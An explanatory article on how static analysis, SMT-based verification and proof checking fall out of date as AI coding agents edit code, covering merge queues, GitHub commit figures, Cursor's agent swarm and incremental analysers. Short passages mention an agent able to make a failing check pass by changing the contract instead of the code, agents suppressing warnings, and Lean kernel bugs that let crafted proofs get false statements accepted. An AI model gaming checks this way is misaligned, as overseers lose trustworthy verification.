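# Keeping static analysis and proof checking up to date when AI agents edit code continuously

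## What do these checks establish, and how does an edit make them out of date?

Static analysis derives facts about a program's behaviour from its code, without running it. In proof checking, someone states precisely what the code must do, a person or a program writes a mathematical proof that the code does it, and a machine checks the proof. Nearly every compiler and code editor includes some static analysis. Proofs about software are much rarer, though Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites a verified operating system kernel, C compiler and stack of cryptographic protocols.

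Either way, the result applies to one version of the code, and it can't show on its own whether it still holds after an edit. People used to do nearly all the editing, but coding agents now do a growing share. These are programs built around a language model that explore a codebase, change it, test the changes and repair what fails. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes how a result can go out of date unnoticed. An agent verifies that some behaviour matches a reference and records this in a note. Later, one number in a lookup table changes, which makes the note false even though no file is missing and the project still compiles.

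On GitHub, the code-hosting service, a commit is a recorded change to one or more files, and a pull request proposes changes that collaborators can accept or reject. Continuous integration runs automated builds and tests whenever someone commits a change. The same check can run at more than one point in this process. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a setup in which a type checker and several rule-based tools run beside the agent as it works, then again in continuous integration on clean machines.

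### A length field and a buffer

Take a small program that receives messages. The first two bytes of each message encode a length, and the program sets aside a buffer (a block of memory) of that length.

```
readLength(header):
    n := 256 * header[0] + header[1]
    if n > 4096 then n := 4096
    return n

load(header):
    size := readLength(header)
    return allocate(size)
```

Two bytes can encode any number up to 65,535, so `readLength` caps the result at 4096. Suppose `allocate` draws on a pool of 8192 bytes, and a larger request crashes the program. The program is safe as written, and each family of checks establishes this in a different way.

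### Type checkers and analysers

A type checker confirms that each operation receives the kind of value it requires. Here, it confirms that `readLength` returns a whole number and `allocate` accepts one. A rule-based analyser looks for patterns, and one of its rules might flag any allocation whose size comes straight from a message. Data-flow analysis follows values through the code and, according to Clang's *Data flow analysis*, can draw conclusions about all paths through a program.

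In the example, a data-flow analyser that tracks ranges would start with `n` between 0 and 65,535. On the path where `n` exceeds 4096, the next line sets it to 4096. On the other path, `n` is already 4096 or less. The analyser joins the two paths and finds that `readLength` returns a value from 0 to 4096. It can store this as a summary, a description of the function that it uses in place of the body when analysing callers, and conclude that `load` requests at most 4096 bytes.

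A pass means that the tool found no fault of the kind it looks for. If the analysis is sound, the code has no such fault, as long as the analysis's stated assumptions hold. *In Defense of Soundiness*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that to cover every possible execution, a sound analysis also has to allow for some that never happen. For example, an analyser that ignored the condition in the `if` might keep the range at 0 to 65,535 and falsely warn that `load` can exhaust the pool.

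Missed faults come from the opposite choice, which is to leave out some program behaviour. According to the 2015 manifesto, all known realistic whole-program tools did this on purpose. A JavaScript analyser may assume that `eval`, which runs text as code, does nothing. TypeScript's type system is unsound too, but the manifesto calls it very useful in practice. With rule-based tools, a pass can mean even less, because someone may have switched the warning off. The setup in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* lets the agent suppress certain warnings if it gives a reason, and the developer found those exceptions a good place to start a code review.

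### Verifiers that use an SMT solver

Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, check code against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do. For a single function the specification usually takes the form of a contract. The precondition must be true when a call begins, and the postcondition must be true when it returns. A contract for `readLength` could be:

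```
requires  header has at least two bytes
ensures   0 <= result <= 4096
```

According to the guide to Dafny, the caller must establish a function's precondition and can then rely on its postcondition. The function can rely on the precondition and must establish the postcondition. The verifier turns these requirements into proof obligations, each a single logical statement. One obligation is that `readLength` returns a result from 0 to 4096 for every header of two or more bytes. Another is that, in `load`, any number from 0 to 4096 satisfies the precondition of `allocate`, which sets the limit at 8192. To check the second obligation, the verifier uses only the contract of `readLength` and ignores its body.

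The obligations go to an SMT solver, a program that tries to decide logical formulas. It looks for a counterexample, such as a header whose result exceeds 4096. If it proves that none exists, the obligation holds. It can also run out of time or return "unknown".

So a pass means that the code meets its contract on every input the precondition allows, provided that the verifier, solver and compiler work correctly. A failure is harder to interpret. The Dafny guide says the two main causes are a real conflict between code and specification and a prover that was not "clever" enough, and that it can be difficult to tell which applies. In the second case, the failure is a false alarm. Verification can also miss faults when the contract leaves out a requirement. For example, a version of `readLength` that always returned zero would be useless but would still satisfy the contract above.

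### Proof assistants

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author can state almost any mathematical claim about the code but must supply a proof. One theorem about the example is that `load` requests at most 8192 bytes for every header of at least two bytes. A short proof uses a lemma that `readLength` returns at most 4096 and the fact that 4096 is less than 8192.

A small component called the kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof. Most proofs are produced by tactics, programs that build proof steps automatically. Lean's kernel checks whatever they produce, so a bug in a tactic does not let a false theorem through. Kleppmann sees this as an advantage for language models, which can invent nonsense without much harm because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the agent tries again.

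A proof that the kernel accepts establishes one exact statement, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The Lean manual therefore separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It also warns that Lean shows its usual mark of success even when a theorem depends on an unfinished one, where the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a proof. A separate command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals the missing proof.

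The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, two releases six days apart, Lean 4.32.1 (2026) and Lean 4.32.2 (2026), fixed bugs that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. The second bug could be exploited even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

A proof assistant may reject a bad proof of a true theorem, so a rejected proof does not show that the code is wrong. This is the closest a proof assistant comes to a false alarm. Missed faults also occur, as in a real case much like the example. Ten agents had written lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that decompressing its compressed data restores the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent then attacked the library with 105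 million generated inputs. The verified code had no memory faults, but the part that reads archive headers had no theorems at all. It requested as much memory as the header specified without checking the length, so a 156-byte file could crash the program. The other fault was in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof about a running program assumes to be correct. The runtime added 24 bytes to each requested size. For a request close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the program could then read far more data into the buffer than it had room for. In the example, the first fault corresponds to a `readLength` without its cap and the second to a broken `allocate`.

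### Three edits

Now change the program. The table applies each edit separately to the original version.

| Edit | Data-flow fact: `load` requests 0 to 4096 bytes | Contract: `readLength` returns 0 to 4096 | Theorem: `load` requests at most 8192 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `n` to `len` | Holds | Holds, but the solver may fail to prove it again | Holds; the proof survives unless its text mentions `n` |
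| Raise the cap to 6000 | False; the range is now 0 to 6000 | `readLength` fails, `load` passes | True, but the old proof fails |
| Weaken the postcondition to "at most 65,535" | Holds | `readLength` passes, `load` fails | True, but the old proof fails if the lemma changes too |

The rename doesn't change the program's meaning, but SMT solvers search by rules of thumb, and a trivial difference in the input can make the search take much longer. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, mention a changed naming convention as an edit that can stop a solver from finding a proof. Their experiment shuffled the order of the assertions in each query, which also preserves the meaning. Depending on the solver and the source, between 0 and 9 percent of randomly chosen queries were unstable, meaning that run times varied enormously or that some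 orderings timed out and others did not. For one solver, Z3, the share was 29 percent on hard queries from one type of checker. The queries came from tools other than Dafny, so these figures don't carry over to it directly. Part of the problem looks fixable. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, found that the order of the search could change how early Z3's limit on the length of a chain of deductions took effect. Their fix, now in Z3 5.0, cut the switching between "proved" and "unknown" by 94 percent on a set of queries known to be unstable.

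Raising the cap does change behaviour, and each tool shows the effect in a different place. The analyser has to revise its fact about `load`, which nobody edited, but it gives no warning because 6000 is within the pool. The verifier reports an error in `readLength`, where the edit was made. The proof for `load` still passes, but it assumes that `readLength` meets its contract, which is no longer true. (If the programmer had declared `readLength` as a Dafny function instead of a method, callers could still see its body and the edit would have affected `load` too.) In the proof assistant, the lemma is now false, so the proof of the theorem fails even though the theorem is still true. Replacing 4096 with 6000 in the lemma fixes the proof. This is the simplest form of proof repair, which means changing an old proof so that it holds again. Deleting the cap would break the same lemma and look like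 the same failure at first, but `load` could then crash the program.

The third edit doesn't change the executable code, and the analyser ignores contracts, so its results stay the same. The verifier now rejects `load` because it can assume only that the size is at most 65,535. In the proof assistant, the lemma serves as the contract, and weakening it has the same effect. A stricter precondition would also shift work to the callers, because each would need a proof that it satisfies the new precondition.

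### Falling behind

An edit's impact set is the set of functions, facts or proofs whose results the edit may change. It depends on the check as well as the edit. In the table, raising the cap affects two functions for the analyser and one for the verifier. The impact set also depends on the tool's precision. In the test codebases that Hsu and colleagues generated, a tool that tracked changes by file would have marked about 88 of 96 behaviours as suspect, although the changes affected only about 17.

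The safe response to an edit is full re-analysis, which computes every result again. Incremental analysis instead updates the results for the previous version, aiming to take time proportional to the size of the change, regardless of the size of the codebase (Szabó, Erdweg and Bergmann, 2021, *Incremental Whole-Program Analysis in Datalog with Lattices*). Ideally, it gives the same results as full re-analysis, a property called from-scratch consistency. However, Wang, Bin and colleagues, in *Incremental Program Analysis in the Wild*, found some inconsistent results when they tested two incremental analysis tools on 4,084 real commits.

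Verification lag builds up when edits arrive faster than a check can finish. Each check has its own lag, which is the number of commits, or the time, between the newest code and the newest version the check has finished on. If the latest commit is number 120, and the type checker has finished on commit 119 and the proof checker on commit 90, the lag is one commit for types and 30 for proofs.

A check can fall behind because it takes machine time to run, or because it has failed and the code or the proof needs fixing. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) reports the two times separately for a project in which an agent repeatedly audited a large codebase against a written specification. In each of the 17 rounds, the audit took 7 to 45 minutes, and generating the corrections took another 15 to 60 minutes. The audits were an AI's reading of the code, which doesn't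 prove that the code meets the specification.

Extra computers can shorten the first kind of delay when the obligations are independent. They help less with repair, which has no fixed length and may not succeed. In *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026), an OpenAI model had the old proofs and three attempts to re-prove each Python component after an update. It succeeded in 14 of 24 trials. A single failure can also cause both kinds of delay: a solver that times out after a rename uses up machine time and creates repair work, even though the code was correct.

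Some repairs need a decision as well as work. If an edit raises the cap to 6000 and the contract still has 4096, the verifier can show that the two conflict, but it cannot determine which number the programmer wanted. An agent told only to make the check pass could change either one.

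## How fast do agents change code, and what happens if every edit must pass a check first?

The largest public figures on how quickly edits arrive come from GitHub, which has counted commits in more than one way, so they need careful reading.

### What GitHub has counted

GitHub's figures imply two very different rates of yearly commit growth, about fourteenfold and 2.7-fold. In April 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) quoted GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, who put the platform's traffic at 275 million commits a week, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025. That pace would produce 14 billion commits in 2026, and Daigle expected more. The 1 billion agrees with *Octoverse* (2025), GitHub's annual report on the platform's activity. But *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the next edition counts 12.9 billion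 commits for almost the same period, the year to September 2025, and 34.3 billion for the year after, a 2.7-fold increase.

Another figure comes from a statement after an outage, which Engadget covered in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026). A further figure comes from GitHub's engineering blog, which Smith summarises in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (2026).

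| Period | Commits | Where GitHub gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 986 million | 2025 annual report |
| Year to September 2025 | 12.9 billion | 2026 annual report |
| One week, spring 2026 | 275 million | Chief operating officer |
| One month, summer 2026 | 2.9 billion | Statement after an outage |
| September 2026 | 7.38 billion | Engineering blog |
| Year to September 2026 | 34.3 billion | 2026 annual report |

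These figures can hardly all measure the same thing. In late April, GitHub said its highest monthly figure so far was 1.4 billion. Even if every month through April had reached that peak and every month from May to August had reached 2.9 billion, adding September's 7.38 billion would leave the year's total well short of 34.3 billion. The unit of the oldest figure is also unclear. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses both "pushes" and "commits" for the same 986 million, although a push is an upload that can contain several commits.

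The growth figure for pushes is probably the most reliable. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains that GitHub recalculated its 2024 and 2025 totals with matching definitions, and that the latest year's 17.9 billion pushes still exceeded those two years combined. According to the engineering blog, monthly pushes rose from 0.69 billion to 3.35 billion in a year.

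All these totals mix the work of people, agents and ordinary scripts. For pull requests, GitHub also reports how many began with an agent's draft: 17 percent in March 2026 and more than 40 percent, or 110 million, in September. The number of these agent-drafted pull requests grew about sixfold over that period. These figures imply that there were about 108 million pull requests in total in March and fewer than 275 million in September. Pull requests without a detected agent therefore seem to have grown too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those were probably agents' work as well, since GitHub treats its figure as a minimum. GitHub's share counts only pull requests that an agent first drafted, so it doesn't measure how much of the final code agents wrote.

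Agents' pull requests are also somewhat broader. Rojas reports that 87 percent of them change more than one file, compared with 79 percent of other pull requests. Each one may therefore have a larger impact set, though the number of files changed is only a crude measure of that.

A commit, on the other hand, may be a very small step. Brian Celenza, the GitHub engineer whose post Smith summarises, writes that an agent working in a tight loop commits after nearly every action. In the 2026 annual report there are about 26 commits for every merged pull request (one that collaborators accepted into the project). The ratio is rough because many commits never reach a pull request, but checking only what is about to merge could take a small fraction of the runs needed to check every commit. The agent would then get feedback later, when it might already have built more work on a mistake.

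### How much checking already runs

GitHub Actions, the platform's continuous integration service, ran for 500 million minutes a week in 2023, 1 billion in 2025, and 2.1 billion in a week of 2026 that hadn't finished yet, according to Daigle. Those 2.1 billion minutes are equivalent to at least 208,000 machines running day and night for a week. Divided by the 275 million commits Daigle reported, they come to more than seven and a half minutes per commit.

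Runs have grown a little more slowly than pushes. In September 2026 Actions ran 3.26 billion times, four times as often as a year earlier, while pushes grew 4.9-fold. So there were about 1.2 runs per push in 2025 and just under one in 2026. This is weak evidence that checking has fallen behind, because Actions is also used for other jobs, such as publishing software, and a single run can contain many checks or none.

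GitHub itself has struggled with capacity. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) describes a plan from October 2025 to increase capacity tenfold. By February 2026, the company had decided it needed to design for thirty times its current scale, mainly because of agents. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores during 2026. The August outage, which lasted more than seven hours, began when traffic reached a new peak and one component in a data centre failed to scale with it.

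### Machines and waiting times

Each codebase has its own queue, so the platform's total doesn't determine whether a particular check falls behind. Figures for single codebases are scarcer. The AI coding company Cursor reported a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour in an experiment described below. Rickard's *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour* reports 695 an hour for two weeks while agents rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in the language Rust. Rickard gives no source for this number and is building a product for storing agents' commits, so it may be unreliable.

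Suppose λ edits arrive each hour and each check takes S hours on one machine. Then λS edits arrive, on average, while a single check is running, and keeping up takes at least λS machines working in parallel. At 1,000 commits an hour and 7 minutes a check:

λS = 1,000 × 7/60 ≈ 117 machines

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* reports audits that took from 7 to 45 minutes. If every audit took 45 minutes, checking the same stream of commits would require 750 machines.

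This minimum leaves no slack. Commits arrive in bursts, so a queue forms even when there is enough capacity on average. For one machine, random arrivals and a fixed checking time, the average wait before a check starts is

ρS / 2(1 − ρ), where ρ = λS

and ρ is the fraction of the time that the machine is busy. With four commits an hour and 7-minute checks, the average wait is about 3 minutes. With eight an hour the machine can still keep up, but the average wait is 49 minutes. A large pool copes with bursts much better than one machine does, though its queue also lengthens sharply as the spare capacity runs out.

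Checking systems also need spare capacity to recover from interruptions. In its availability report for April 2026, GitHub (2026) said that an error on 20 April stopped one widely available form of code scanning from starting on new pull requests for more than four and a half hours. At 1,000 edits an hour, about 4,600 would have piled up unscanned. A pool of 150 machines running 7-minute checks could clear that backlog in 16 hours while handling new arrivals. A pool of 117, the minimum needed to keep up with new arrivals, would take 67 days.

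### Why the order of changes matters

Enough machines can check any number of changes separately, but two changes that pass separately can fail together. In the earlier example, `readLength` capped sizes at 4096 bytes and `allocate` drew on a pool of 8192 bytes. If one agent raises the cap to 6000 and another shrinks the pool to 5000, either change alone is safe. With both, a message can request 6000 bytes from a pool of 5000 and crash the program. The agents edited different lines, so Git, the system that stores the versions, would combine their work without reporting a conflict.

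A merge queue prevents this by combining each proposed change with the latest main branch, the shared version of the code, and checking the result before admitting the change. The simplest queue finishes checking one change before it starts on the next. It would admit whichever of the two changes came first and reject the other.

The drawback is that checks now run one after another. If each check takes 7 minutes, the queue can process fewer than nine changes an hour, however many machines are available. If 1,000 changes arrive each hour, after a day the queue will have processed about 205, and nearly 23,800 will be waiting.

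Even without a check, storage puts edits in some order. GitHub has kept five full copies of each repository, and a push finishes only when the slowest copy has received it. Smith says that in the replacement GitHub is building, only moving a branch to its new version requires agreement across the system. That should make pushes much faster, but it won't change the time a merge queue spends on analysis or proof.

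### Batches, and the cost of finding the culprit

A merge queue can run faster if it tests several changes as a batch and admits them all when the batch passes. If each change fails with probability p, independently of the others, a batch of k passes with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02, a batch of 20 passes about 67 percent of the time and a batch of 50 about 36 percent.

When a batch fails, the queue still has to find the change responsible. The simplest method is to test every change in the batch separately, which brings the average number of checks per batch to 1 + k(1 − (1 − p)^k). The table assumes that there is one machine, that each check takes 7 minutes, and that checking a batch takes no longer than checking a single change.

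| Batch size | Chance that the batch passes | Average checks per batch | Good changes admitted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 85% | 2.2 | 31 |
| 20 | 67% | 7.6 | 22 |
| 50 | 36% | 33 | 13 |

Under these assumptions, the best batch size is eight, which gives less than a fourfold improvement. Larger batches do worse because they fail more often. Running one check at a time, the queue would need batches of 117 to keep up with 1,000 commits an hour, and only 9 percent of those batches would pass.

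The queue can find a bad change with fewer checks by halving the batch. It tests one half, keeps whichever half contains the fault, and repeats. Finding a single bad change among 20 takes at most five extra checks, and the queue needs one more to confirm that the other 19 work together. Including the original failed check, good changes in that batch can wait 49 minutes instead of 7. The search is harder when a batch contains more than one bad change, as 18 percent of failed batches of 20 and 42 percent of failed batches of 50 do.

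There is a limit to how clever the search can be. A check that returns only "pass" or "fail" supplies at most one bit of information. Finding out whether a change is bad, when 2 percent are, requires this many bits on average:

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14

Sorting the good changes from the bad therefore takes at least 0.14 checks per change. At 1,000 commits an hour and 7 minutes per check, that requires at least 17 machines, compared with 117 for checking each commit separately. Many analysers and verifiers can get by with fewer checks because their error messages point to a function or a line, though that location doesn't always lead to the right edit. In the earlier example, weakening the postcondition of `readLength` produced an error in `load`, which nobody had touched.

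The assumption about checking time is reasonable for full re-analysis, which takes about as long whether one function has changed or twenty. With incremental analysis, a batch of 20 edits might take almost as long as 20 separate checks, in which case batching would save very little.

### Testing ahead of the results

Speculative testing uses more machines instead of larger batches. The queue starts checking the first change on top of the main branch. At the same time, it checks the first two changes together, the first three together, and so on. If every check passes, all the changes can merge after 7 minutes. If the third change fails, the queue removes it and restarts every later check, because those checks included the faulty change.

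With a 2 percent failure rate, the queue gets through 50 changes on average for each failure. Each failure costs the changes behind it another full check. However many machines there are, then, the queue can handle at most

1 / pS = 50 changes every 7 minutes ≈ 429 an hour

That is about fifty times faster than checking one change at a time, but less than half of 1,000 an hour. With only 117 machines, the rate would drop to about 388 an hour. To reach 1,000, the failure rate would have to fall below about 0.9 percent, or the check would have to take 3 minutes instead of 7.

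A queue could also prepare for failures by testing versions that leave out one of the earlier changes. Doing this for each of 117 waiting changes would take 6,903 checks instead of 117. It would be better to find changes that cannot affect each other and put them in separate queues. That requires a reliable impact set for each change. If an impact set is too small, the separate queues could let through a combination of edits that the merge queue is meant to stop.

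The failure rate in these formulas includes false alarms. When an SMT solver times out on correct code, the queue has to remove or retry the change, as it would for a real fault. An unstable proof can therefore delay many unrelated changes.

### The merge-queue fault of 23 April

A merge queue can itself have bugs, as GitHub's did on 23 April 2026. The bug affected "squash" merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one. When the queue squash-merged two or more pull requests as a group, it produced incorrect merge commits, and later merges undid changes that the queue had already admitted. GitHub counted 658 repositories and 2,092 pull requests affected. No data was lost, because Git still had every commit, but the main branches had the wrong contents, and GitHub couldn't safely repair all of them automatically.

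GitHub's status log, *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), gives the affected period as 16:05 to 20:43 UTC. GitHub posted that it was investigating at 19:50, nearly four hours after the fault began. The log also lists merges by rebase, another way of combining commits, as affected, but GitHub later said they were not. According to The Stack, customers alerted GitHub to the problem, and Daigle called it an edge case that the company's tests didn't cover.

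A merge queue's guarantees hold only if the main branch ends up with the code that passed. If one pull request had added the cap to `readLength`, a fault like this could have removed it during an unrelated merge. Checking the main branch again after each merge would catch that. This second check would take more machine time, but it can run without holding up the queue.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor has run agents both with and without a check that every edit must pass. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser during a week of uninterrupted work. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, published in February, gives the company's full account. Planner agents divided the project into tasks for worker agents, which each edited their own copy of the code. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents, all on one large machine.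 Over the week, the system made 10 million tool calls (single actions such as running a command) and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin doesn't give the average commit rate.

Coordination had already been a problem in Cursor's earlier versions. When agents shared a file that only one could lock at a time, 20 agents did only as much work as one to three. A later version had an "integrator", an agent that controlled quality centrally and kept the workers from all trying to merge at once. It soon became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it. Cursor tried changing the integrator's instructions, then removed it.

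Requiring every commit to be completely correct also slowed the system badly. One small mistake, such as a typo or a changed interface between two parts of the program, could halt all the work. Workers left their own tasks to fix it, and many of them made conflicting edits. The queue arithmetic leaves out this disruption because it only covers removing and retrying the failed change.

Cursor then let agents commit code with errors in it and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin reports that the error rate stayed "small and constant", although the code was perhaps rarely free of errors. However, Lin publishes no error counts and doesn't define an error. The two examples, a typo and a changed interface, are mistakes that a compiler usually catches. Errors that nothing detects wouldn't be included in the rate, so they could accumulate while it stayed constant.

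In an outside report, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) describes the browser as buggy and incomplete, and a Cursor engineer told Goldman that it wasn't ready to replace Chrome. Cursor presented it as a research project and never intended it for outside use. Cursor sells coding agents, so it has a reason to present the results well.

For releases, Lin suggests a separate "green" branch. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the code and quickly fix whatever was broken in it while others kept working. Waiting for a clean commit instead might not work. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 hourly commits introduce an error and each error lasts half an hour. Then about 10 errors are present at any moment. If they occur independently, the chance that a randomly chosen version has none is about 1 in 22,000.

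A green branch would also give slower checks a stable version to work on. If an agent took a snapshot every hour, and fixing and checking it took 30 minutes, the newest checked version would be between 30 and 90 minutes old. At Cursor's peak rate, that is a verification lag of 500 to 1,500 commits. The fixes would also have to go back into the main code, or the next snapshot would contain many of the same errors.

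Disk speed was another limit. Hundreds of agents were compiling the browser at the same time, together reading and writing many gigabytes of build files per second, and compiling took time they could have spent writing code. Git and Cargo, Rust's build tool, also use shared locks, which barely affect one developer but can delay hundreds of agents on one machine. Analysers and proof checkers that store large intermediate results could also be limited by disk speed, in which case adding processors wouldn't help.

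In a later run, the agents split the browser into many self-contained crates, the units that Rust compiles separately. This left the code badly broken, and the agents needed a few days to get it close to working again. Lin reports that the agents spent far less time waiting for compilation in this run, and that throughput was several times higher than in earlier ones. The split probably accounts for a good part of the gain, because after an edit Rust only has to recompile the crates that changed and those that depend on them. It may not account for all of it, because Cursor had also changed the agents' instructions.

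## How does an analyser reuse its earlier work after an edit?

Splitting Cursor's browser into crates let the Rust compiler skip every crate that an edit couldn't affect. Incremental analysers do the same with smaller pieces, such as a function, a statement or a single fact. They store each result with its dependencies and, after an edit, recompute only the results that may have changed. Loops are the hardest part because a result inside a loop can depend on itself.

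Wang and colleagues distinguish incremental analysis from three other ways to save time. Selective analysis uses the most precise and slowest methods only where they are likely to matter. Parallel analysis divides the work among processors. Demand-driven analysis computes only what it needs to answer a particular question. To find how many bytes `load` can request, for example, it examines only `load` and `readLength`. These three methods can speed up the analysis of a single version, whereas incremental analysis needs results from an earlier one. A tool can combine these approaches, and some of the systems below are both incremental and demand-driven.

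### Stored queries and early cutoff

rust-analyzer, which supplies code editors with error messages and completions for Rust, uses a library called Salsa to store its results. The analysis consists of queries, each of which may call other queries. Salsa runs a query, stores the answer, and records which files and other queries it read. It also numbers the versions of the code. For each answer, it notes the version in which the answer last changed and the latest version for which it has confirmed the answer.

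Suppose a tool of this kind analyses the message-reading program from earlier. The query `body(f)` extracts the code of a function `f` from the source file, without comments or line numbers. `range(readLength)` computes which numbers `readLength` can return, and `range(load)` computes how many bytes `load` can request. Someone adds a comment to the file, then asks for `range(load)`.

1. `range(load)` depends on `body(load)`, which depends on the file. The file has changed, so the tool reruns `body(load)`. The result is the same as before.
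2. `range(load)` also depends on `range(readLength)`, which depends on `body(readLength)`. The tool reruns `body(readLength)`, gets the same code again, and keeps the stored answer to `range(readLength)`.
3. Nothing that `range(load)` read has changed, so the tool returns its stored answer too.

The tool has repeated two quick steps and no range analysis. This is called early cutoff. If a recomputed result is unchanged, nothing that depends on it runs again. The cutoff can also come later in the chain. If someone replaces the `if` in `readLength` with `min(n, 4096)`, the code changes, so `range(readLength)` has to run again. The result is still 0 to 4096, so `range(load)` doesn't run.

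Early cutoff depends on what the queries return. If `body` included line numbers, adding a comment at the top of the file would change its result for every function below, and the analyser would have to recompute all their ranges.

Adapton, an earlier research framework, stores the dependencies as a graph. After an edit, it immediately marks every result that depends on the change as possibly out of date, but it recomputes a marked result only when something needs it. Newer tools for coding agents also update only part of their data. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) describes a code index that recomputes whatever a file change affects and publishes it as a single new revision.

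A basic system of stored queries can't handle a query that depends on its own answer. Analysing a loop, or two functions that call each other, produces such queries, so analysers need an extra method for these cycles.

### Function summaries

Infer, an analyser developed at Meta, stores a summary of each function. Szabó and colleagues explain that Infer relies on the analysis being compositional, which means the analyser can work out a function's summary from the function's code and the summaries of the functions it calls, without looking at its callers.

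Add a third function to the example. It reads two messages and keeps both buffers in memory at once:

```
loadPair(first, second):
    return load(first), load(second)
```

`loadPair` calls `load`, which calls `readLength`. The pool still holds 8192 bytes, just enough for two buffers of the largest size. The table shows the summaries for two separate edits to `readLength`.

| Summary | Original | Rewrite the cap as `min(n, 4096)` | Raise the cap to 6000 |
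|---|---|---|---|
| `readLength` returns | 0 to 4096 | 0 to 4096, recomputed | 0 to 6000, recomputed |
| `load` requests | 0 to 4096 bytes | Reused | 0 to 6000 bytes, recomputed |
| `loadPair` requests | 0 to 8192 bytes | Reused | 0 to 12,000 bytes, recomputed |

After the rewrite, the analyser examines one function and stops. When the cap rises to 6000, the summary of `readLength` changes, so the analyser also examines `load`. The summary of `load` changes too, so it examines `loadPair` and warns there that two messages can exhaust the pool. Nobody had edited `loadPair`, and it doesn't call `readLength` directly, so an analyser that looked only at the edited function would miss the fault.

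Reanalysis can also stop partway. If `load` had its own cap of 4096, its summary would be the same after the edit, and the analyser wouldn't reanalyse `loadPair`.

Summaries are a coarse unit of reuse because changing one line means analysing the whole function again. *Demanded Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (Stein, Chang and Sridharan, 2021) says that systems that analyse code one function or file at a time scale well to industrial codebases in continuous integration, but weren't designed to respond instantly while someone is typing.

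How often a summary changes depends on how much it records. A summary that gave only the type of the result would stay the same after both edits, but the analyser couldn't use it to find the fault in `loadPair`. Szabó (2023) describes a similar conflict in CodeQL, another analysis system, where the features that make an analysis precise also let a small edit affect results far away.

### Reviser: clear and propagate

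Within a function, an analyser can reuse results statement by statement. Arzt and Bodden (2013), in *Efficiently updating IDE-based data-flow analyses in response to incremental program changes*, introduced Reviser, which does this for two families of data-flow analysis called IFDS and IDE. (IDE here stands for a mathematical framework and has nothing to do with code editors.)

IFDS turns data-flow analysis into a search for paths through a graph. Suppose the analysis tracks which variables may hold a password. The graph has a node for every pair of a statement and a variable. For the assignment `y = x`, it has edges from `x` to `x` and from `x` to `y`, because afterwards both variables hold whatever `x` held before. It has no edge from `y` to `y`, because the assignment overwrites the old value of `y`. A variable may hold the password at a statement if a path leads from the start of the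 program to the node for that statement and variable.

This works when the analysis is distributive, meaning that following each fact separately and combining the results gives the same answer as following the facts together. IDE extends the method by attaching a value to each fact, such as the constant that a variable holds.

Reviser stores the paths from the start of each function to its statements. The paths that reach the end of the function form its summary. After an edit, Reviser updates these paths.

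1. It compares the control-flow graphs of the two versions, which show the possible orders of the statements, and lists the differences.
2. For each difference, it goes back to the nearest earlier statement that no change can reach.
3. From there, it moves forward through the function. At each statement it clears the old results, then computes new ones.
4. Where two branches meet, clearing may have removed valid results that came from a branch without changes. A second pass restores them by propagating from every branch.
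5. At the end of the function, it checks whether the summary or a return statement has changed. If neither has, it leaves the callers alone.

Loops complicate the second step. Arzt and Bodden give an example in which a loop subtracts one from `a` and then sets `a` back to 42. Deleting the reset changes the value that reaches the subtraction on the next iteration, even though the subtraction comes earlier in the code and was not edited. If Reviser started from the subtraction, it would reuse an old result that depended on the deleted line, so it recomputes from before the outermost loop.

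Arzt and Bodden accepted some unnecessary work because finding exactly which results are out of date can take longer than recomputing them. They also tried early cutoff at every statement, but this made Reviser drastically slower because the solver follows many facts at once and the comparisons forced parallel threads to wait for each other. Comparing results only at the end of a function avoided this. The 2013 version still worked out from scratch which functions call which for each new version of the program.

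### Matching the old code to the new

To reuse earlier results, Reviser must first identify which statements are the same in both versions of the program. A framework called Soot translates the Java code into simpler steps, and Reviser compares the text of those steps. For example, Soot splits `x = x + y + z` into two steps and stores the sum of `x` and `y` in a temporary variable such as `$stack7`. Soot numbers these variables in order, so inserting a statement earlier in the function can change `$stack7` to `$stack8` and renumber every later temporary variable in the function. The text then no longer matches, even though the calculation is the same.

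*Increasing the Precision of IR Mapping for Incremental Dataflow Analysis* (Jana, Goradiya and Khedker, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. The algorithm first compares the source files to find the unchanged lines. Soot labels each step with the line it came from, so the algorithm can go through an unchanged line's steps in order and pair each old temporary variable with the new one. If it can't match a variable, it leaves that variable out and the analyser recomputes its facts. This takes time, but a wrong match could attach an old fact to a different calculation.

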